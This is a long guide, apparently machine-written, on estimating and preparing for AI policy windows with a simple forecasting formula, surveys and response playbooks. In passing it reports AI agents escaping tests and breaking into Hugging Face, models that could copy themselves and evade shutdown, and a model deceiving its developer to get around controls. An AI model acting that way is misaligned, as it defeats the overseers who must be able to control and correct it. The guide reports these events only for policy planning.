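Anyone who wants to influence a decision has to guess how soon a chance might come, even with so few past cases to go on. It helps to make a guess that you can check later. The procedure below takes about a day and needs only a spreadsheet.

1. Choose one decision. Write down what you want, who can decide it and by when. "Better AI policy" is too vague. "Congress requires frontier developers to report serious incidents by the end of 2027" will do.
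2. List up to five triggers that could make those people willing to decide. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) includes a section on general warning signs that can supply candidates.
3. Estimate how often each trigger occurs, and how likely it is to open a window for action that helps you.
4. For each trigger, name something you could observe beforehand that would change your estimates.
5. Record every number with its date and a reason, and set dates to review them.

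You also need to decide in advance what counts as a window. For legislation in Congress, you might require that someone who controls the agenda starts negotiating the text of a bill. By that test, the Senate talks of September 2026 were a window, but the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act in July was not.

### The formula

For each trigger, multiply four numbers:

*s* = λ × *a* × *w* × *f*

- λ is the number of such events you expect in a year.
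- *a* is the chance that the relevant people notice the event and attribute it to AI.
- *w* is the chance that it then opens a window.
- *f* is the chance that the window favours your aim.

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. For example, *w* applies only to events that people have noticed and attributed to AI. The result, *s*, is the number of useful windows you expect from that trigger in a year.

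Adding up *s* for all the triggers gives the total, *S*. This is an expected number, not a probability, and it can be greater than 1. If windows open independently and at a steady rate, the chance of getting none in a year is exp(−*S*), so the chance of at least one is:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*S*)

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not forecasts.

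| Trigger | Events per year (λ) | Noticed and attributed (*a*) | Opens a window (*w*) | Favours your aim (*f*) | Useful windows per year (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.160 |
| Loss-of-control incident | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.252 |
| Infrastructure attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.042 |
| Total (*S*) | | | | | 0.454 |

The chance of at least one useful window in the year is 1 − exp(−0.454), or about 36 per cent. Loss-of-control incidents account for more than half of the 0.454. Infrastructure attacks are the most likely of the three to open a window once people have blamed AI for them, but they add little because they are rare and hard to attribute.

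Past cases can help you estimate the rates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos make three capability jumps in about four years, or 0.75 a year. This count includes only jumps that people noticed, so it corresponds to λ × *a* (0.8 in the example) rather than λ. Multiplying it by *a* again would count the chance of being noticed twice.

### How long the window stays open

You may not be able to use a window even if one opens. Suppose that windows last eight weeks on average and are equally likely to close in any week, which makes their length exponentially distributed. The chance that a window lasts at least *t* weeks is then exp(−*t*/8). Someone who needs *t* weeks to act should count only the windows that last that long:

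*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*S* × exp(−*t*/8))

Someone who needs one week can use 88 per cent of the windows and has about a 33 per cent chance of using one during the year. For someone who needs 12 weeks, those figures fall to 22 per cent and about 10 per cent.

Windows in Congress may last less than eight weeks on average. In September 2026, the window for passing an AI safety law before the midterms lasted about eight days. If that were the average, someone who needs a week would have a 17 per cent chance of finishing in time, and someone who needs 12 weeks would have almost none. Windows are also more likely to close in some weeks than others, because recesses and elections are scheduled in advance. When there is a known deadline, the number of weeks left before it is a better guide than an average.

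Catching a window doesn't guarantee success, either. If the person who needs one week succeeds in one useful window out of five, the chance of getting the decision that year is about 8 per cent.

### Which number matters most

To find out which estimates deserve more work, change one at a time within a range you find plausible and see how far the answer moves. The ranges here are invented too:

| Number changed | Value in the example | Range tried | Chance of a useful window |
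|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incidents per year | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 25% to 51% |
| Chance that such an incident opens a window | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 23% to 47% |
| Capability jumps per year | 1.0 | 0.5 to 2 | 31% to 46% |
| Chance that a window after a jump favours your aim | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 28% to 44% |
| Infrastructure attacks per year | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 35% to 42% |

Varying the estimate for infrastructure attacks across a ninefold range hardly changes the answer, so studying power grids would do little to improve it. The estimates for loss-of-control incidents matter much more.

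The time you need to act matters at least as much as anything in the table, and it is the number you can control most. Cutting it from 12 weeks to 1 week more than triples your chance of catching a window.

### Events that come together

The formula assumes events are independent, but the two disclosures of July 2026 were not, because OpenAI's led to Anthropic's. Officials also responded to both together, so counting them as two separate chances would overstate the odds.

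Suppose that loss-of-control incidents always come in pairs, and that each pair offers only one chance of a window. The rate in the example then falls from 1.5 to 0.75 a year, and the chance of a useful window falls from 36 to 28 per cent. But two disclosures close together may alarm people more than one would. If a pair has a 70 rather than 40 per cent chance of opening a window, the chance of a useful window rises to 34 per cent. The simplest fix is to count episodes instead of disclosures, and to estimate *w* for the whole episode.

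Windows can also depend on each other because the same people decide after every event. If the leaders of Congress are equally likely to be open to your aim (*S* = 0.908) or opposed enough to block it (*S* = 0), the average *S* is still 0.454, but the chance of a useful window falls to 30 per cent. When one person could block you every time, you can calculate *P* separately for each attitude that person might have and then average the results.

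### What would change people's minds

The chance that an event opens a window depends on how other people react, and your own reaction is a poor guide to theirs. Some of the best evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023, they asked two groups of 11 people what would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) by 2100.

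The sceptics were two AI experts and nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups hardly converged, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants became less worried, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's jump in capability.

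The researchers then collected forecasts on 33 possible events, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate each event's "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether it happens. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the person's forecast a lot.

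Today's risk estimate has to equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In one of the study's illustrations, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her estimate to 28 per cent. If AI doesn't show this, her estimate must fall to about 15.7 per cent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20. By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't give more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent.

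These are the median answers for some of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
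| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.1% | 80% | 21% |

The METR question was the best for reducing disagreement, but it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Much of that would come from the event *not* happening, which would reassure the concerned group a little. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned). The two groups shared none of the other questions in their top fives.

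An event that convinces you may therefore not convince the decision-maker. David Sacks, for example, took the hacking abilities of Mythos seriously but called the warnings of extinction a hoax. A good estimate of *w* starts with what the decision-maker has said would alarm them and whom they trust. A Treasury official might listen to a bank's head of security sooner than to an alignment researcher.

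The study is a limited guide to politics because none of the 22 participants was chosen for holding public office. It also measured beliefs about a catastrophe by 2100, and people can support a law without changing those beliefs. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were far too high.

The answers also varied with how long people thought. Participants spent about ten minutes on one version of the question about AI killing people in two events, and about an hour on another. In the quick version, such events would have raised the concerned group's median to 37 per cent, but in the longer one, the median if the events happened was 17 per cent, lower than if they did not. Differences in wording, chance, or an expectation that society would respond to such a shock may explain this. Whatever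 the reason, it makes sense to spend most of your day on the two or three estimates that matter most.

### Asking the people who decide

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find out what would change someone's mind. In interviews, 21 experts and three superforecasters each estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, then named events that would change their estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, either outright or if an earlier event had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into what the person would believe if it happened and if it didn't.

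The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, had eight superforecasters rate them, and compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The top question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual. It scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum, where the maximum is the information someone would gain by learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28 per cent.

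The factor of nine is imprecise because there were only eight raters. We would also expect interviews that ask for informative events to produce more informative questions than websites, which don't select questions for this purpose. But the top question matters for a model of windows because it combines harm with a failure to respond. These superforecasters would find a disaster that governments handled badly especially informative about the long-term risk.

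The full method took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. You could talk to three people close to the decision, such as a committee staffer, a former official and an industry lobbyist. You could ask each of them to name an event that has at least a one-in-ten chance of happening in the next two years and would make the decision-maker reconsider. If nobody can name one, your estimate of *w* is probably too high.

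### Where to find numbers

Surveys can supply starting values, though they rarely measure exactly what you need. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35 per cent. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031.

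Multiplying 0.62 by 0.25 gives a chance of about 15.5 per cent by 2031. A probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*, so 15.5 per cent over about five years is 0.034 a year, or one event in about 30 years. This figure is rough because it comes from multiplying two medians. The rate is far below the 0.3 in the invented example, but an attack could open a window by disrupting fuel or water supplies without doing nearly that much damage.

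Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the models were already out. Someone hoping for government control of frontier models would surely have considered the restriction a window. A forecast can exclude events that matter to your model, so it helps to check its exact wording before using the number.

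Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too cautious. In April and May, LEAP's panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median answers were between 3 and 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR measured Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

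Political forecasts seem to be worse. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that well-known AI forecasters have done well on technology and badly on politics and culture. For example, the scenario *AI 2027* is roughly on track technically, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, and the labs still compete independently. Nardo and Todd disagree less than they seem to, because the forecasters Nardo has in mind extended technical trends, while many superforecasters assumed that progress would be slower.

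This suggests that your λ for capability jumps may be too low if it comes from cautious generalists, and it is a reason to put wide ranges on *w* and *f*. People may also change their minds more slowly than you expect. LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again just after Mythos appeared. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

AI systems can now provide a second opinion on your estimates. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots in a summer 2026 forecasting tournament. But most of your estimates are conditional, such as the chance of a window *if* an incident happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and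 that experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

Alexander also distinguishes a conditional forecast from a causal one. Suppose a worried government both investigates more incidents and passes more laws. Windows would then often follow incidents even if the incidents didn't cause them. This matters if you plan to publicise an incident in the hope of opening a window, but not if you only want to predict windows.

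### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is something you can observe early that should change one of your estimates. It is most useful if you decide in advance how much you will change the estimate. For example, you might write, "If METR reports another escape from a company's test by March, I will raise λ for loss-of-control incidents from 1.5 to 2.5."

To track the rate of loss-of-control incidents, you could look for behaviour that spreads from laboratory tests into ordinary products. IST based its severity levels on this progression, and warns that people often dismiss the early signs as glitches. For capability jumps, you could follow METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of regular estimates of catastrophic risk by four frontier models. In September 2026,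 their median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47 per cent. Each model's estimate was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that AI would be more capable by March 2027 than that model had forecast. A large change in these forecasts is a reason to review your own, but all four models' estimates may reflect the same news.

Counts of AI incidents can easily mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. Dividing the count by a measure of use, where one exists, gives a better indicator. Anthropic's three break-ins, for example, come to about one per 47,000 test runs. If the company ran twice as many tests next year and found six break-ins, the count would double but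 the rate would stay the same.

Reports also arrive late. The delay averaged 170 days in the 75 self-driving vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, so a quarter with few reports may only mean that nobody has reported the incidents yet. For *a*, the chance of attribution, the useful signs are whether companies keep enough records to trace an incident and whether they have to disclose it.

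The best indicators for *w* and *f* are often political and easy to follow, such as which proposals have a finished text, whether someone who controls the agenda supports one, and what that person has said about AI since the last trigger. In late 2026, the most obvious date to watch in the United States was the start of the new Congress in January.

### Writing predictions down and scoring them

You can't tell from one year whether 36 per cent was a good estimate, because either outcome is quite possible. Smaller predictions will test your judgement sooner. You could estimate the chance that the European Commission opens a formal investigation of OpenAI by January 31, 2027, or that a congressional committee votes on one of the three frontier AI proposals by the end of March. Ten or twelve of these are enough to begin with.

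A common way to score your forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between your probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If you gave 70 per cent to something that happened, your score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it didn't happen, your score is 0.49. Lower is better. If your average is above 0.25, you would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question, which always scores 0.25.

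You can also check your calibration, for example by seeing whether about 30 per cent of the events you gave a 30 per cent chance happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas. You will need far more than a dozen predictions for this, because even if you are perfectly calibrated, there is about a 15 per cent chance that five or more out of ten events with a 30 per cent chance will happen.

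Some predictions are worth recording in public, where you can't quietly change them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions from the interview study, along with the risk of extinction if each event happens.

We suggest reviewing the model every three months, and again about a week after any trigger on your list. You can avoid overreacting to one event by treating your earlier estimate as if it were past data. For example, if you expected 1.5 loss-of-control incidents a year and trust that estimate about as much as two years of observations, it counts as three incidents in two years. If four more then occur in a year, you have seven in three years, so the new rate is about 2.3 a year. That is well above your earlier estimate but below the latest year's figure of 4.

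### Common errors

Hindsight makes a past event seem more predictable than it was. After the break-ins of July 2026, it was easy to believe that an agent was bound to escape from a test that year. A dated record shows what you expected beforehand. It also stops you from redefining a window afterwards to count a disappointing result as a success, for example by deciding that introducing a bill was enough.

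Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely. Suppose you give a 10 per cent chance that a hostile state uses AI to cut off an American city's power next year, a 30 per cent chance that investigators would then prove it within a month, and a 20 per cent chance that Congress would then respond with the law you want. The whole scenario has a 0.6 per cent chance of happening (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2).

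A list of vivid scenarios will also leave out events nobody imagined. Few people would have listed one researcher's resignation as a trigger for Senate negotiations. You can allow for such events by adding a row called "something else". If you expect 0.1 useful windows a year from it, the answer in the invented example rises from 36 to 43 per cent.

The most harmful error may be to assume that every window favours your aim. If you ignored *f* in the example, you would expect 0.925 favourable windows a year and put the chance of at least one at 60 per cent instead of 36. The example also gives a 38 per cent chance of at least one window that does *not* favour your aim. Someone who wants incident reporting should therefore be about as ready for a Congress that suddenly wants to speed AI up, or to pass a weak law and move on, as for one that wants to require reporting.

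## How to prepare, and whether to count on a window at all

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that no event will by itself persuade the public that AI is dangerous, because people grasp what an event means only if they already understand the danger behind it. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it judges that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people are debating end-of-life care instead of AI.

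ChatGPT shocked Elmore, who knew that many linguists had expected a machine to need built-in rules of grammar to hold a conversation. Within months, Elmore had left a job in another field and started PauseAI US. Most people who tried ChatGPT did nothing similar. Elmore concludes that what advocates gain from a warning shot depends on how well they have prepared people for it.

Claude Mythos only looks like a counterexample. It moved security officials who had mostly ignored warnings about AI, but their own work on software flaws had prepared them well, even though AI safety advocates hadn't.

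Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, has a different worry, that alarm may produce the wrong defence. France responded to the threat from Germany in the 1930s by working harder on the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, and in 1940 the German army went around it. He gives three reasons not to rely on a shock from AI:

- It may never come in a useful form. Safeguards could stop amateurs from misusing AI, so that the first serious harm comes from a determined group, with no smaller disaster beforehand.
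- People may miss it. Investigators could take so long to establish AI's part in an attack that politicians have moved on.
- It may draw attention to the wrong issue. If AI causes mass job losses, politicians will call unions and employers, who may distrust the people now working on frontier AI.

Leicht also suspects that the first shock has the largest effect, because politicians take positions after it and then defend them. Anyone who already has a proposal "might not get a better policy window than today".

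The events of 2026 count against part of Leicht's argument. He expected near misses to attract little attention, but Mythos and the agents' break-ins both made headlines around the world without doing much damage. Governments also responded to several shocks in a row. His point that a shock can lead governments to act on the wrong issue holds up better, since the deaths of teenagers led to laws on chatbots and children that do little about frontier models.

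*The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues more urgently for acting now. Its author, who runs a think tank, believes Anthropic's Fable 5 opened a brief window of attention while policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks. The author tells readers to discount the argument because the think tank does this kind of advocacy.

### Preparing without waiting

Preparing for a window means doing the work of persuasion now and keeping a draft ready, instead of putting that work off until the window opens. When readers objected that politics does move in bursts, Elmore agreed, but replied that people who have laid no groundwork can't simply jump in when something big happens. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to divide their time than about what to do.

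Work that is useful with or without a window can be worth more on average than work that is useful only if one opens. Suppose there is a 36 per cent chance of a useful window next year. A proposal worth 10 points if the window opens and nothing otherwise is worth 3.6 points on average. Work worth 6 points with a window and 3 without one is worth about 4.1 (0.36 × 6 + 0.64 × 3).

A good example of such work is Leicht's suggestion that policy organisations invest in identifying AI's role in crimes and disasters quickly, while politicians are still paying attention. The same skill would help prosecutors and insurers even if Congress did nothing. Accident investigations can also help engineers learn from a failure, whether or not it alarms anyone, as air-crash investigations do.

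Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that keep options open and allow a faster reaction later, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports, and data on how AI affects jobs. He concedes these are not enough. The research organisation RAND has proposed a similar approach for the whole US government. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, its "Freedom of Action" strategy includes technology to verify possible international agreements and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

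Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before there is political will to use it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. But they think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want an Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism.

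An off switch is less clearly worthwhile in every future than better investigation is. A government may use a power for purposes its designers didn't intend, as the Commerce Department did when it used export law to take Anthropic's models offline. People who distrust the government in power have a reason to oppose an off switch even if they accept the case for a halt.

### Write the proposal first

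*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives an example of a ready-made proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find software flaws, evidence that it had done so would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed.

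The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega borrowed each part from existing American rules for nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research, which gives a hesitant legislator a precedent to cite.

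But the proposal covers only publicly released models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the proposal would not have covered the most prominent incident of 2026. Ortega notes that the same approach could extend to internal use. Checking a prepared draft against each new incident would help people find and fix gaps like this one while there is time.

A proposal can also be too large for the window. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Negotiators couldn't adopt all of that in a few weeks, but they might adopt one of its supporting plans, such as the one for transparency. It helps to have a smaller version ready for a small window, as well as the full proposal.

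### Know the people who will decide

Leicht imagines the night a legislator first gathers the staff to ask what they think about AI. The staff will probably phone people they already know, and a stranger with a better draft may not reach them for a week.

This kind of trust comes from being useful in quiet periods, for example by explaining a technical report accurately or admitting that a favourite proposal has a weakness. Leicht also recommends alliances with groups that frontier AI specialists have neglected, such as unions and researchers on AI ethics. A shock might suddenly make any of them influential. But partners want something in return, and a proposal that has to satisfy everyone may end up doing little.

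### The first 72 hours, week and month

Justin Shovelain and colleagues suggest a written playbook for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after a warning shot. It should specify who drafts the public explanation, who briefs policymakers, which experts can support the account, what to ask for and which foreign counterparts to contact. It should also include answers to likely bad reactions. They point out that proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory could have led countries to restrict dangerous virus research, or to expand it in greater secrecy.

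The 72-hour limit is a useful discipline, though the research on news framing doesn't establish it as a deadline. One way to divide the work is:

| Period | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Check the facts with the company, the victim or an independent investigator. Publish a short account of what is known and unknown. Call the people who can decide and make one request. | Guessing at the cause |
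| First week | Send the full text. Offer briefings from experts outside your organisation. Explain the flaws in rival proposals. Contact counterparts abroad. | Adding new demands |
| First month | Correct your first account where it was wrong. Ask for a hearing or vote on a particular date. Decide whether to accept the smaller version. | Stretching the story to keep it in the news |

A good plan leaves room for corrections, because early accounts are often incomplete. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face left out much of what people later learned about its agents. Someone who had repeated it as the whole story would have looked naive. Guessing that the truth was worse might have turned out right, but only by luck.

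### Decide in advance what would make you act

In the excitement after an event, it is easy to treat almost anything as proof of what you already believed. One remedy is to write down beforehand what evidence would make you act. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies this idea to AI developers. A tripwire capability is something an AI model can do that would make strong and possibly expensive precautions necessary. It is the "if" in an "if-then commitment". If a model has the capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if that is needed to put them there.

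Karnofsky looked for capabilities that met five criteria. Each had to have a plausible route to harm, be hard to make safe, threaten very large damage, be specific enough to test, and be likely to emerge relatively soon. By very large damage he meant some real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He arrived at six candidates:

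- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the best intelligence agencies
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
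- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up

He paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume that it might be dangerous in the real world, even without proof, because no better test would remain.

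Karnofsky thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others, because the damage was hard to estimate. Yet a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws changed US policy more than any other model. The capabilities that would do the most harm aren't necessarily the ones that open windows for action, so a planner needs to watch for both.

### What happened to one set of tripwires

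Anthropic had built its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around similar thresholds. On February 24, 2026, it released a third version that dropped the implied promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous.

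Karnofsky found a wide "grey zone" between the two, in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that if one company paused in this situation, outsiders would mostly think it was crying wolf.

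The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same perverse incentive, since declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have obliged the company to adopt very costly protections or stop. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure. He now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. His best example is a public goal to protect against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, which made many parts of the company cooperate.

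In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. This objection is serious because outsiders can't rely on a commitment that a company rewrites as soon as it becomes hard to keep.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Milder consequences for admitting this may have helped, but so may METR's published finding that the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

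A practical way to plan a response to AI events is to reserve more demanding actions for stronger evidence. A credible rumour might justify a phone call, while only a confirmed incident would justify a public campaign. It also helps to have someone with nothing to gain decide whether the condition for acting has been met.

### Testing escalation rules on real incidents

Governments face a similar problem when they decide which incidents companies must report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within the rules' scope. The assessor escalates some events immediately, such as a developer losing control of a model. For the rest, the assessor considers whether the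 incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, how far it spreads across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

Under the criteria, five cases called for escalation, including the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude. Two called for an alert and three for no international response. The exposed database of an AI agent platform called only for an alert, because researchers found it before the exposure did serious harm. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin called for no response, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

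The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented. No single image would have triggered escalation, so the assessors had to group them. They did the same with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking among roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached the required severity in any one category of harm, so the decision to escalate them seems to have depended partly on judgement.

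They identify four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53:

- **Waiting for harm:** under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.
- **Judging each incident alone:** many small harms with the same cause can go unreported. EU rules for financial firms, by contrast, require them to group related computer failures.
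- **Thresholds that don't work in practice:** the AI Act refers to breaches of fundamental-rights law, which a developer can't easily measure. One SB 53 threshold is clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- **Looking only for separate events:** some harms continue all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring their normal level and responding when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

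The July 2026 break-ins happened after this analysis, but they illustrate the first weakness. The damage was modest, yet OpenAI's loss of control over its agents would have justified immediate escalation under the eight criteria. SB 53 does have one trigger that requires no harm, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and it might have applied here.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria fail. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents, and there is no agreed list of correct answers to check the results against. The study's most useful warning for planners is that developers usually see the danger first and have the least reason to report it. A plan that depends on a company announcement may therefore never start.

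### Rehearse

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that a public authority keep a registry of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would show which plans needed changing. Companies might resist because the plans would reveal their trade-offs and limit their freedom, while most of the benefit would go to others.

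A small organisation can rehearse its response to an AI event in an afternoon. One person plays a sceptical committee staffer, another plays a journalist, and a third announces halfway through that the first news report was wrong. The exercise is likely to expose simple problems, such as a draft that only one person can find or a director who must approve every statement but cannot be reached.

### Careers built around a few bursts

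An essay on careers from the summer of 2026 argues that individuals should plan for windows too. In an ordinary career, a person might do about the same amount of good each year for 30 years, so it makes sense to spend the first few on qualifications. The essay predicts that the next one to four years of AI development will be critical, and puts the chance that AI can fully automate its own improvement within a year at about 10 per cent. If these estimates are roughly right, a few unpredictable windows could account for most of what a person in AI policy achieves.

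The model is the COVID-19 response in March 2020. Some of the people who mattered in it had spent years on pandemic plans, while others were well placed and acted quickly. The essay advises people to do useful work now, stay close to where windows open, and keep enough freedom to change course. It also recommends running many small experiments and retrying ideas that failed, because an audience that ignored a proposal in March may welcome it in August. It claims that many people have become leading experts on a narrow policy question within 12 months.

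That last claim is plausible for new subjects that few people have written much about. But studying people who rose quickly invites selection bias, because it leaves out those who tried the same thing and failed. The essay does remind readers that their own strengths will differ.

Expertise that takes a long time to build also mattered in 2026. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic within days because its officials knew export law. Rinehart, a veteran of AI policy, was frustrated by a sudden influx of people with little technical background and even less policy experience. Established experts have an interest in making this complaint, but a newcomer who doesn't know how a committee works can easily waste a short window.

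For people with some experience, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* recommends 20 to 200 hours of reading about AI and meeting people in the field, followed by job applications. At five hours a week, the reading and meetings would take one to ten months, so someone who spent years learning banking or public health can add AI to that expertise fairly quickly. A six-year doctorate depends much more on AI progress being slow, though it may still suit someone who expects the important decisions to come later. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd takes seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated within a few years, but argues that almost anyone can help with the transition, even without a technical background.

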